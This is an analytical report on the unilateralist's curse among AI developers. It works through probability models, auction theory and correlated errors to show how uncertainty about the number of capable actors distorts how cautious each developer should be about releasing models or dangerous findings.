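# How not knowing the number of capable AI developers distorts the correction for the unilateralist's curse

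## The unilateralist's curse and why correcting for it needs a headcount

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take a step too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can take it alone. Each actor judges the step honestly, but some overestimate its value, and the actor with the most favourable judgement can go ahead whatever the others decide.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, illustrated the problem with a sports team planning a surprise birthday party for its coach. Most of the players want to keep the secret, but one thinks it would be more fun to tell the coach in advance and lets word slip. The surprise depends on every player's silence, so a bigger team would be less likely to keep the secret.

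A recent case from AI has the same structure and higher stakes. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided to keep their methods private. A well-meaning laboratory could disagree with that decision because it might think that full publication would push slow organisations to replace their encryption sooner, and that this benefit outweighed the help to attackers. If any laboratory with the same discovery reached that view and published, the two companies' restraint would no longer keep the methods private. It is unclear how many laboratories have made the discovery. The companies gave no number and said only that "American labs are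 not the only research labs".

A capable actor is anyone who could take a given step alone, whether or not they want to and whether or not others know about them. The actor count, N, is the number of capable actors for that step at a given time. An actor that understands the curse can correct for it by requiring stronger evidence before it acts, and the evidence should be stronger the more others could act. An actor with the wrong N will therefore correct by the wrong amount.

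### How the risk grows with the number of actors

Bostrom and colleagues model N capable actors considering the same step. The step's true value, V*, is its contribution to the common good and is the same whoever takes it. Nobody observes V*. Each actor's estimate equals V* plus a random error, and the errors are independent of one another. A naive actor takes the step whenever its own estimate is above zero.

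Suppose the step is harmful, so that V* is negative. An actor will still judge it correctly as long as its error is smaller than −V*, the overestimate it would take to make the step look good. Write F for the cumulative distribution function of the errors, that is, the probability that an error falls below a given size. One actor then judges correctly with probability F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, all N actors judge correctly with probability F(−V*)^N, and the chance that at least one of them wrongly acts is

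1 − F(−V*)^N.

Repeatedly multiplying a probability below one by itself shrinks it towards zero, so the chance of a mistaken step approaches certainty as N grows. The only exception is a step so harmful that no possible error could make it look good.

The probability that at least one actor takes the harmful step rises quickly with the number of actors. Suppose V* = −1 and errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. A single naive actor then takes the step 15.9% of the time. The figure is 29.2% with two actors, 49.9% with four, 82.2% with ten and 96.8% with twenty (calculated for this report). Bostrom and colleagues wrote that the probability passes 50% at four actors, but the exact value is just under 50% at four and 57.8% at five.

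Beneficial steps are not exposed to a matching risk of being missed. If V* = 1, the step fails to happen only when every actor underestimates it enough to hold back, and with four actors the odds of that are below one in a thousand. One overly cautious actor does no harm as long as another is willing to act, but one overly optimistic actor is enough to cause the full harm of a bad step, so the group leans towards action even though no individual in it is biased. Bostrom and colleagues compared this with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result often used to justify majority voting. The average of many independent estimates tends to get closer to the truth as the group grows, but the outcome in a unilateralist situation depends on the highest estimate, which drifts further above the truth.

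The unilateralist's curse can arise even when every developer means well. Self-interest can make things worse, but it is a separate problem. A developer that profits from a harmful step has a reason to take it even if it judges the harm accurately, and correcting for the number of actors does not remove that reason.

The unilateralist's curse does the most harm when nobody can reverse the step. If a group can undo a mistake, it wastes effort, and actors who disagree may repeatedly reverse each other's decisions. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run and alter it, is effectively irreversible. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company acknowledged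 that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were released, and some US laboratories were slowing their own releases over security risks.

The same reasoning applies in reverse when a project needs everyone's agreement. A single pessimist can then block it, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with a veto, so good projects fail too often.

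### Reasoning from the decisive case

Auction theorists studied a version of this problem first. When bidders have only rough estimates of what a good is worth, the winner is usually someone who overestimated it, and the resulting overpayment is called the winner's curse. To avoid overpaying, a careful bidder re-estimates the good's value on the assumption that its own bid wins, which implies that everyone else's estimate was lower. It then bids below its first estimate.

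Bostrom and colleagues applied this reasoning to the unilateralist's curse. An actor whose evidence favours the step can ignore the possibility that somebody else will take it anyway, because then its own choice changes nothing. Its choice settles the outcome only in the decisive case, where no one else takes the step. In that case, all the others have looked at their own evidence and held back, which is itself evidence against the step. The actor should combine this with its own evidence and go ahead only if the step still looks good. It can assume the others' restraint from the start, without waiting to see what they do, because its decision has no effect in any other case.

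This reasoning raises the threshold for how good the step must look to an actor before it acts. How much higher the threshold should be depends on N, because restraint by nineteen other actors is a much stronger warning than restraint by one.

The right threshold also depends on what the other actors do, since they can reason in the same way. Once they have raised their own thresholds, they hold back even when their evidence is mildly favourable, so their restraint is weaker evidence against the step than it would be from naive actors. When everyone uses the right threshold, an actor whose estimate falls exactly on it should value the step at zero, assuming that all the others' estimates fell below it.

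Bostrom and colleagues calculated this threshold for a case in which the true values of possible steps follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, and each actor's estimate has noise of the same variance. A lone actor should act on any estimate above zero. With two actors, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on an estimate above 1. The expected true value in this case is half the estimate, so an estimate of 0.54 by itself implies an expected value of about 0.27. If the other actor's estimate is below 0.54, the expected value falls to zero (calculated for this report).

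Raising the threshold makes actors much less likely to take a harmful step and only modestly less likely to take a beneficial one. With four actors and a step whose true value is −1, raising the threshold from zero to 1 cuts the chance that at least one of them takes it from 49.9% to 8.8%. If the true value is 1, the chance falls from 99.9% to 93.8% (calculated for this report).

Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could follow the calculation exactly, because people only approximate ideal reasoners and the value of a real decision is seldom a single number that they can compare with a cut-off. They offered the calculation as one of several ways to satisfy a looser principle, under which each actor should reduce its likelihood of acting alone by enough to remove the curse. Actors can also satisfy it by sharing evidence, voting, or using similar group rules.

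Bostrom and colleagues also raised the harder objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who did what most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have kept quiet had he deferred to the others who held the same clearance. One reply is that lone actors' successes may be more memorable than their failures. A stronger one is that past societies may have been far too deferential, in which case the curse did some good by offsetting that deference. Where fear of authority or of rivals' disapproval already holds actors back, raising the threshold for action makes an overcautious group more cautious still. The case for the correction is strongest where independent action is easy and wins praise, which they thought true of much modern science.

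### A version with two signals

The normal-distribution model is awkward to calculate with. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), the working paper that preceded the published article, sketches a simpler example in a note. Each actor sees either a green light, which favours the step, or a red light, which counts against it. A green light is correct 75% of the time.

The complete model also assumes that the step is equally likely to be good or bad, and that taking a bad step does as much harm as missing a good one. Each actor's light is right with probability 0.75 whether the step is good or bad, and the lights are independent given the kind of step. The actors cannot communicate. Those who see red never act, and those who see green act with probability a, the acting rate. A naive actor has an acting rate of 1.

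With only two possible signals, an actor cannot require slightly stronger evidence, so it lowers its acting rate instead of raising its threshold as in the other model. The rate can be read as a proportion, so an actor with a rate of 0.43 goes ahead on 43% of the occasions when the evidence is favourable. This reading makes the rate easier to accept for a company or a government, where acting at random may look odd.

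Suppose four of five actors are naive and the fifth sees green, which makes the odds 3 to 1 that the step is good. In the decisive case, the four naive actors have all held back, so they must all have seen red. Each red light divides the odds by three, which lowers them to 1 to 27, a probability of under 4%, and the fifth actor should clearly hold back too. But if all five actors instead reason this way, they all hold back whatever they see. Their restraint then carries no information, so the odds return to 3 to 1 and the fifth actor should go ahead.

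The way out of the circle is an acting rate between nought and one, at which the others' restraint exactly cancels the actor's own green light. When the step is good, another actor holds back with probability 1 − 0.75a, and when it is bad, with probability 1 − 0.25a. For N − 1 other actors the balance requires

3 × [(1 − 0.75a) / (1 − 0.25a)]^(N−1) = 1.

Writing K for 3^(1/(N−1)) and solving for a gives, for any N of two or more,

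a = 4(K − 1) / (3K − 1).

The table sets out the results, all worked here. A lone actor, to whom the formula does not apply, simply follows its light.

| Actor count (N) | Chance that naive actors take a bad step | Best acting rate (a) | Chance of a bad step at that rate | Chance of missing a good step at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.00 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 44% | 1.00 | 44% | 6% |
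| 3 | 58% | 0.70 | 44% | 11% |
| 5 | 76% | 0.43 | 43% | 14% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.22 | 43% | 17% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 0.11 | 43% | 18% |

Two actors need no correction in this model. If one sees a green light and the other sees red, the two signals exactly cancel, so the decisive actor faces even odds and gains nothing by holding back. From three actors on, the best rate falls quickly. In large groups it is close to 2.2 divided by N, so doubling the number of actors roughly halves it.

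The correction stops the danger from growing but does not remove it. Twenty naive actors take practically every bad step, while twenty actors at the best rate take 43% of them, about the same share as three or five would. As a result, they also miss more good steps. Counting both kinds of mistake, the group errs 27% of the time with three actors and 30% with twenty, against 25% for one actor deciding alone. The published thresholds look more favorable because they apply to a setting where an actor can hold out for very strong evidence, which a light that is right three times in four never supplies.

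### Why no single actor gains by breaking ranks

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that the best shared rule for a unilateralist situation is also a Nash equilibrium, which means that no actor can improve the expected result by changing its own behaviour while the others keep to the rule. The actors in his model want the same outcomes, have the same chances of seeing any given piece of evidence and cannot communicate, so whatever rule one of them works out, all of them will use. Not every rule that is best for a group is an equilibrium. Companies that fish the same waters may all be better off with a limit on catches, but each may do better still by exceeding it.

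The probability that nobody acts is a product with one factor for each actor, so the expected result changes linearly when a single actor changes its own acting rate. Suppose that all the actors follow the best shared rule, but one of them could improve the expected result by switching to a different rule. Since the actors are identical, any of them could make the same improvement, and the expected result would also improve if they all shifted very slightly towards the new rule together. This contradicts the assumption that the shared rule was the best one.

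Ten years later, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, proved the same for any game in which all players receive the same payoff and interchangeable players use the same strategy. They also showed that the result survives small departures from its assumptions, so if the players' payoffs differ slightly, a player can gain only slightly by deviating. This helps when applying the theory to AI developers, whose aims overlap but aren't identical, though it helps little where their interests differ greatly.

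The equilibrium is weak whenever the best rule involves chance. Armstrong showed that a single actor can then change its random choices without altering the expected result. In the two-signal model with five actors, a developer that acts every time it sees a green light, instead of 43% of the time, does no expected harm as long as the other four keep to 43%. If all five act on every green light, the overall error rate rises from 29% to 38% (calculated here). Developers therefore have no reason to leave the rule but little reason to follow it, which makes it fragile when they cannot see what the others are doing.

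Armstrong also pointed out that the actors would plausibly do better if they could take different roles. Emmons and colleagues gave the example of two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. If each taxi tosses a coin, half the time both go to the same place and one group is stranded. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, but if they agree that one goes home and the other to work, everybody is served. Emmons and colleagues proved that, outside certain degenerate games, players can always improve on a best shared rule that relies on chance by jointly making some change that treats them differently. In the two-signal model, five actors would cut their error rate from 29% to 25% by leaving the decision to any one of them. However, dividing up roles requires contact between the actors or a convention they all already know.

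### The number inside the correction

All the thresholds and acting rates above are for a particular N. Armstrong's proof assumes a fixed number of identical actors, and his equilibrium holds for that number. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged this dependence in their published article, where they wrote that conditioning on the decisive case "typically requires knowing or estimating the number of other agents". An actor does not have to identify the others, and under some of the group rules it does not even have to reason about the decisive case. But a developer that uses the two-signal model and cannot tell whether it is one of five or one of ten does not know whether to go ahead on 43% of favourable occasions or on 22%.

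Bostrom and colleagues' historical cases suggest how hard it can be to count the actors capable of releasing information. Until the late 1970s, by their account, only four governments were thought to possess the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. A count of the four governments would have missed the magazine. Joseph Rotblat, the Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, had no count of capable actors either. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments and could release the same information.

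Bostrom and colleagues were more open about this difficulty in their 2013 working paper than in the article that followed. They observed that participants in a unilateralist situation may not know of each other's existence, and that finding the best acting rate requires estimating both the number of agents and how often their information is wrong. In a note to the threshold calculation, they explained that real cases would depart from it because other actors will probably start from different beliefs, their information will overlap, and their number will be uncertain. They wrote that the equations could accommodate all this, but that doing so would require "a far more complex model that needs several priors", a prior being the probability an actor assigns to each possibility before seeing its evidence. One of those priors would have to cover N, the number of agents, and they did not build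 the model.

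## Who counts as a capable actor

A developer cannot assign probabilities to different values of N until it knows which actors to count. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, lists AI labs, technology companies, universities, nations and open-source communities as independent actors in AI development, and describes their number as large and growing. This is enough to show that no single actor can coordinate the field, but it does not give a developer a value for N, because these actors cannot all take the same actions. Few universities could afford to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), but any of their researchers could publish a dangerous technique.

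### One count for each step

Bostrom and colleagues call a situation unilateralist when each member of a group can take or block a step "regardless of the cooperation or opposition of other members of the group". This suggests counting an actor as capable of a given step if it could carry out that step even if everyone else objected and refused to help.

AI development involves at least four such steps, and each has its own N.

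| Step | What an actor needs | Who might qualify besides the leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Chips, data, skilled staff and a great deal of money | A state with a large programme of its own |
| Deploying one inside an organisation | A copy of the model and the hardware to run it | A business partner or a thief with a copy |
| Releasing one as a public service | A copy and the hardware to serve many users | A cloud company with a copy |
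| Publishing the weights | A copy | A single employee with access to the files |

One action can change how many actors are capable of another. For example, once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can deploy the model on it, whereas before only those with a copy could.

The step also needs a narrow definition, because in the basic model of the curse it has the same value whoever takes it. Releasing an AI model with strong safeguards against misuse is a different step from releasing it without them, so a developer that counts all the actors capable of either step gets the wrong number for both.

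A developer that counts only the rivals eager to release leaves out capable actors whose restraint is evidence against releasing. Other capable actors would refuse whatever their evidence showed, perhaps because a release would ruin their business. They also belong in N, but their acting rate is zero, so they add nothing to the risk and their restraint carries no information.

Counting only known actors gives too low a number, because a laboratory that has announced nothing can publish model weights as easily as a famous one.

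A group that could build the system within a year is only near-capable today, and whether to count it depends on how long everyone has to hold back. The group will not be ready in time to matter if a developer delays a release by a month so that software companies can fix flaws in their products, but it will be capable long before the end of a three-year delay. N therefore depends on the length of the delay as well as the step being considered, and falling training costs make that length more important.

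### Borderline cases

Suppose a lab belongs to a parent company. If the lab needs the parent's approval to release a model and the parent needs the lab's staff, neither can release it alone, so the two count as one actor. If the parent can order a release over the lab's objections, the parent is a capable actor, and the lab is a second one only if it could release the model without permission. The power to veto a release does not make the parent a capable actor, but it can prevent the lab from being one.

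It is harder to say whether a government that might take over a lab counts as a capable actor. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) discusses it alongside the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the US government direct private industry for national defence. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic from military contracts, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

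Blacklisting a company reduces its business but leaves it in control of its models, so the power to blacklist does not make a government capable of deploying them. The power to seize the weights would make it capable, if it could use that power in time and had engineers to run the system. A government that could commandeer four labs adds one actor to the count, not four, because it makes one decision.

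Some organisations have rights to model weights that another company trained. Under terms that OpenAI published in October 2025, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's model weights and could pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its own. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone declared AGI, its models would be subject to thresholds on computing power.

An organisation with a right to the weights becomes capable only once it has a usable copy. A contract may then forbid it to publish them but does not physically prevent it. It is simplest to treat a legal ban as lowering the holder's acting rate, and to remove the holder from N only if somebody could stop it before publication was complete.

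### Organisations that chose not to build the capability

An organisation that could have built a capability but judged it too dangerous cannot take the step, so it is not part of N. However, Bostrom and colleagues warned that leaving such organisations out of a vote on the step might skew the result towards those who thought well of the step and had therefore acquired the means to take it.

The same selection distorts the correction even if nobody votes. The basic model assumes the capable actors' errors average zero. But if the step is harmful, actors who built the capability because they liked the idea of using it will tend to be those who overestimated the step's value.

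An example calculated for this report shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the step's true value is −1 and organisations' estimates of it have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. Each organisation acquires the means to take the step only if an early estimate is above zero. It later makes a second estimate, whose error has a correlation of 0.5 with the first. Only 16% of all organisations would favour the step on the second estimate, but 39% of those that acquired the means would. If errors are independent between organisations, the chance that at least one of three takes the step is 40% for ordinary actors and 78% for self-selected ones. A developer that correctly counted three capable actors but treated them as ordinary would therefore underestimate the risk.

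A developer can treat other organisations' decisions to stay out as further evidence against the step, although this evidence may be weak. An organisation may have stayed out because of the cost, or it may lack information that the builders have. In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues gave the example of a few experts who know how to make HIV transmissible by air. Outsiders cannot fully judge whether to publish that knowledge without learning it, and telling them would amount to publishing it.

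Whether an actor should vote is a separate question from whether it counts as capable. Bostrom and colleagues imagined five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to accept a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. They saw a case for excluding the fifth from the vote, because it would influence the others' decisions without giving up any of its own freedom. It still belongs in N, the number of capable actors, because it can act alone.

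### Why the capable are hard to list

According to Bostrom and colleagues, one advantage of restricting a vote to capable actors is that this group "would, in many cases, be relatively easy to identify". That is true of several of their examples. The Security Council has five permanent members, and a team of scientists that makes a dangerous discovery knows its own members.

Capable AI developers are hard to count because outsiders cannot see what a developer has until the developer uses it in public or describes it. Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models, so a rival that looked only at products on sale would have had no sign that either company could publish the methods. States can keep whole programmes secret. Model weights are also easy to copy, and a theft leaves the original in place, so even the owner may not know how many copies exist.

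Public lists of AI companies do not solve the problem, because their compilers had other purposes. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that the research organisation Epoch AI built to track revenue, funding, staff and computing costs. In September 2025 it covered seven companies. Epoch AI had no formal selection criteria and gave priority to companies near the frontier or of great commercial importance. It classed Microsoft and Amazon as cloud companies, which were outside the dataset's initial scope. These choices are reasonable for a study of the industry's finances, but anyone who used the list to count the actors able to publish model weights would leave out Microsoft and every government.

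### Like-minded actors and the effective number

Even a complete list of capable actors can overstate the danger if the actors think alike. The formula 1 − F(−V*)^N multiplies the actors' probabilities together, which is valid only if their errors are independent. A commenter on *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post about a two-signal version of the problem, objected that the analysis fails when errors are not independent.

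AI companies are prone to the same mistakes because they read the same research, train on similar data and hire from one another. Southern (2026), in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, reported two such moves in one week of June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, was leaving for OpenAI, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, was leaving for Anthropic.

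The effective number of actors is how many independent actors would produce the same risk as the real, partly like-minded ones. Ten actors who always made identical errors would have an effective number of one.

Statisticians use the same idea when they run many tests and want to limit the chance of at least one false alarm. Correlated tests raise that chance less than the same number of independent tests would (*Testing for clustering at many ranges inflates family-wise error rate (FWE)*). *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* uses an effective number of tests instead of the raw count because a correction that assumed independence would be too strict and would hide real effects. A developer that corrects for every name on a list of like-minded rivals risks overcorrecting in the same way.

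Take ten naive actors facing a step with a true value of −1, and let any two actors' errors correlate at 0.5 (worked here). Each error then has a shared part, S, and a private part, e, of equal weight:

error = √0.5 × S + √0.5 × e,

where S and every e are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. An actor wrongly takes the step when its error exceeds 1, which happens when e is greater than √2 − S. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of that normal distribution. For a given S, all ten hold back with probability

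Φ(√2 − S)^10.

If S is zero, at least one actor takes the step 56% of the time. If S is 1, so that everyone leans towards action, the figure is 98%, and if S is −1 it is 8%. Averaging over all values of S gives a 46% chance that all ten hold back and a 54% chance that somebody acts, against 82% for ten independent actors. A single actor holds back with probability 0.841, so the effective number n satisfies

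0.841^n = 0.461, which gives n ≈ 4.5.

Twenty such actors have an effective number of only 6.1.

The effective number also depends on the step's true value and on how cautious the actors are. If the true value is −2, ten actors with the same correlation pose the same risk as 6.2 independent ones. The number is the same if the value is −1 and all ten raise their threshold from zero to 1, because in both cases an actor has to overestimate the step by 2 before it acts. Being like-minded protects less against large errors than against moderate ones, so a developer cannot use one effective number for every decision.

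Correlation makes mistakes rarer for the group but more widely shared when they occur. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, simulated panels of AI advisers with a similar shared component and found that all the advisers can be wrong together more often than if their errors were independent. If developers shared a mistake in this way, persuading one to hold back would achieve little, because several others would be ready to act.

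Developers' judgements of risky steps are too few and too private to measure their correlation reliably, but researchers have measured correlation among AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes under a standard formula from survey statistics.

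That formula measures how much information a vote contains, but the unilateralist's curse depends on how often at least one actor errs. For that, Kohli's data give a higher effective number of independent models. All nine models were right on 290 of 1,000 items, so at least one was wrong on 71%. Nine independent models with the same error rates would have produced at least one error on 97% of items, and about 3.1 such models would produce the observed 71% (calculated for this report). A developer that used the voting figure would underestimate the risk.

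### A hidden state programme or another company

A headcount gives a hidden state programme the same weight as one more AI company, but the two can have very different effects on the effective number. The table adds a tenth actor to nine companies whose errors correlate at 0.5, again for a step with a true value of −1. All figures are this report's own calculations.

| Tenth actor | Chance that someone takes the step | Effective number | Added by the tenth actor |
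|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 4.3 | – |
| Errors correlate with the others' at 0.5 | 54% | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Errors correlate with the others' at 0.25 | 57% | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| Errors unrelated to the others' | 60% | 5.3 | 1.0 |

Another company that draws on the same published research and hiring pool belongs in the second row. A state programme could belong lower down, since its staff may have classified information and little contact with the companies' researchers. But it is unlikely to be fully independent, because its staff can still read public research and build on published weights.

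Work on AI judges suggests the same conclusion, though only by analogy. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. A judge from a new family therefore added more independent information than a new prompt for an old one, but even judges from different families shared many of their mistakes.

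The table also assumes that the tenth actor, like each of the others, has a 16% chance of misjudging the step. A state programme whose officials overrate the step because they fear falling behind might have a 30% chance of taking it, and would add 2.1 to the effective number if its errors were unrelated to the companies'. A cautious programme with a 5% chance of taking it would add only 0.3 (calculated here). A developer that suspects a hidden programme therefore has to estimate both whether it exists and how its officials would judge the step.

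## What other actors' restraint shows when their number is unknown

When nobody has taken a risky step, a developer whose own evidence favours it can explain this in two ways. Other capable actors may have looked at their own evidence and decided against the step, which is a reason to hold back. Or there may be hardly anyone else who could take it, which has no bearing on whether the step is good. A developer that does not know how many capable actors there are has to weigh both explanations, and it can go badly wrong by putting its best guess into formulas meant for a known number.

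### Why the average count misleads

Suppose the other actors in the two-signal model are naive, so each holds back only if it sees red. Each light is right 75% of the time, so restraint by one of them favours "bad" by 3 to 1. If the lights are independent, restraint by five others favours "bad" by 243 to 1, and restraint by nine others by 19,683 to 1 (calculated here).

Now suppose the developer thinks that there is either one other actor or nine, with equal odds. The average is five, but the developer cannot use the figure of 243. It has to work out how likely universal restraint is under each number, and then average those probabilities:

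if the step is bad: ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.75^9 = 0.413

if the step is good: ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.25^9 = 0.125

The others' restraint favours "bad" over "good" by only about 3.3 to 1. Nine naive actors would all hold back from a good step about once in 262,000 times, so if the step is good and nobody has acted, there is almost certainly one other actor rather than nine. The developer's own judgement favours "good" by 3 to 1, which leaves a 48% chance that the step is good. If the developer had assumed five others, it would have put the chance at 1.2%.

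The table shows how much the spread of the developer's beliefs matters. Each row gives equal odds to the listed numbers of other actors, which average five (calculated for this report).

| Number of other actors | Their restraint favours "bad" by | Chance that the step is good, given a green light |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly five | 243 to 1 | 1.2% |
| Four or six | 119 to 1 | 2.5% |
| Three or seven | 35 to 1 | 7.8% |
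| Two or eight | 11 to 1 | 22% |
| One or nine | 3.3 to 1 | 48% |
| None or ten | 1.06 to 1 | 74% |

The average is misleading because restraint is also evidence that there are few actors. A developer might start with even odds on there being one other developer or nine. If it then sees a green signal and supposes that all the others have held back, it should assign a 95% probability to there being only one other.

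Let m be the smallest number of other capable actors that the developer considers possible, and p the probability it gives to that number. If the others are naive, their restraint favours "bad" by at least 3^m to 1 and at most 3^m/p to 1. A developer that sees a 10% chance of being the only capable actor can therefore never get a ratio above 10 to 1, however many hidden actors there might be. Confirming that two others exist raises the minimum to 9 to 1, so confirming a few rivals is more useful here than a better estimate of the maximum number.

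Suspecting that more developers exist can even weaken the warning from their restraint. If there is a 10% chance that the developer is alone and a 90% chance that three others exist, restraint favours "bad" by 4.2 to 1. With twenty others instead of three, the ratio falls to 1.03 to 1 (calculated for this report). At least one of twenty naive actors would almost certainly go ahead, so if the developer's choice does matter, the developer is probably alone.

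These results depend on the other actors being naive. Suppose instead that they have corrected for the curse and act on only 22% of green lights, the best rate for a group of ten. Restraint by nine of them would then be unsurprising and would not rule out a large group. By this report's calculation, the ratio is 1.5 to 1 when there may be either one or nine others, compared with 1.9 to 1 when there are exactly five, so the average is a tolerable guide. Using the average causes larger errors when the other actors are less careful.

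A developer should also consider what its own capability implies about N. If the number of capable organisations in a large pool is equally likely to be two or ten, and each member of the pool is equally likely to be among them, then an organisation that finds itself capable is five times as likely to be one of ten as one of two. This raises the ratio for naive actors only from 3.3 to 1 to 4.5 to 1 (calculated for this report).

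*Information Aggregation in Auctions with an Unknown Number of Bidders* (Harstad, Pekeč and Tsetlin, 2005) gives bidders the same kind of weighting, and one of its examples shows when an average does work. A seller offers many identical objects to either four or eight bidders per object, with equal odds, and each bidder's estimate is within half a unit of the true value. In equilibrium everyone bids as if there were six bidders per object. The average works because the bidder who matters is the one on the margin between winning and losing, and auctions of every size have such a bidder. By contrast, everyone else holding back is far less likely in a large group than in a small one. Even in this example, the price is a twelfth of a unit too low with four bidders per object and a twenty-fourth too high with eight.

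### Auctions with an unknown number of bidders

*Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors* (Lauermann and Speit, 2023) is the closest formal study of the problem. A seller offers one good whose value is either high or low and is the same for every bidder. Each bidder receives a private signal, and high signals are more likely if the value is high. All submit sealed bids at once, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. The only difference from the textbook model is that bidders do not know how many rivals they have. They know the average number, but the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, and may be zero.

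When the number of bidders is known, the winner's curse is worst for low bids. A bidder who wins with a low bid learns that everyone else had an even worse signal, while a bidder with the highest possible signal learns nothing from winning, since they would have won anyway. When the number is unknown, a bidder who wins with the lowest bid has probably won because nobody else came. That is no reason to think the good is worth less, since the number of bidders does not depend on its value. Winning therefore lowers a bidder's estimate mainly for bids in the middle, and the good's expected value, plotted against the position of the winning bid, forms a U.

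In Lauermann and Speit's running example, the good is worth 1 or 0 with equal odds. With five rivals on average, the expected value given a win, leaving aside the bidder's own signal, is 0.50 at the bottom, 0.35 in the middle and 0.50 at the top. With nine rivals on average, the middle falls to 0.25. These expected values are calculated here from their formula. This U shape does not depend on the chance of having no rivals. If bidders know that at least one rival is present, winning at the bottom lowers the expected value somewhat, but winning in the middle still lowers it more when the average number of rivals is large.

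The U-shape upsets the usual equilibrium, in which a better signal always leads to a higher bid. Bidders with fairly low signals do better if they all make the same bid. Ties are broken at random, so a bidder is more likely to win when few others are tied. Low signals are rarer when the good is valuable, so winning a tie slightly raises the good's expected value. A slightly lower bid wins only if nobody makes the common bid, which suggests even fewer bidders and a much higher expected value. Lauermann and Speit call this the "winner's blessing".

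The blessing makes bidders with the lowest signals compete for the highest bid just below the common one. If bids must be in whole cents, they settle one cent below it. If any amount is allowed, there is no highest bid below the common one, because a bidder can always get a little closer. Lauermann and Speit proved that no equilibrium then exists once the expected number of bidders is large enough. Problems can begin with few bidders, as in an example from Harstad and colleagues where a single object attracts either two bidders or some larger number, with equal odds. An equilibrium in which better signals lead to higher bids exists only if the larger number is at most five.

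The U-shaped inference also applies to the unilateralist's curse, because it depends only on the participants' signals and how many participants there are. Winning an auction corresponds to the decisive case, in which nobody else's evidence has passed the threshold for acting. The table shows how strongly the others' restraint suggests that a step is bad, both when there are exactly five others and when their number follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of five. The figures were calculated for this report, assuming that the step is worth either 1 or −1 and that errors in estimating its value are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one.

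| Others act on any estimate above | Exactly five others | Unknown number averaging five |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 22 billion to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 0 | 4,194 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
| 2 | 2.4 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |

Actors with a threshold of −2 would each take the harmful step 84% of the time. If five of them certainly exist and all have held back, they must have seen very strong evidence against the step. If their number is unknown, the likelier explanation for the lack of action is that very few of them exist. Actors with a threshold of 2 seldom act whatever the step is worth, so their restraint reveals little whether or not their number is known. When the number of actors is unknown, their restraint is the strongest evidence against the step if they are moderately ready to act.

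Developers cannot use this as bidders do, because a bidder chooses its position on the curve through its own bid, while the other actors' thresholds set a developer's position. A developer with better evidence should still be more willing to act, because the others' restraint counts equally against acting whatever the developer has seen.

The collapse of equilibrium in the auction does not carry over to developers that want the same outcome. It arises because each bidder wants to win the good and pay less than it is worth, and developers with a shared aim do not compete in this way. Emmons and colleagues' result for teams with a common payoff also applies when chance decides which members of a fixed pool are capable, so the best shared rule is still an equilibrium. Developers that gain by being first are more like bidders, so a collapse is a more realistic worry for them.

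A Poisson distribution also understates how uncertain a developer may be. If the average is 100, the number falls between 80 and 120 about 95% of the time. Lauermann and Speit therefore also considered auctions with either 10 or 100 bidders, equally likely. The expected value of winning then dips for bidders with very good signals too, and a bidder whose signal is at the bottom of that dip wins 44% of the time. If a developer cannot tell whether 10 or 100 organisations could take a step, the second explanation for the others' restraint matters in cases that are likely to arise.

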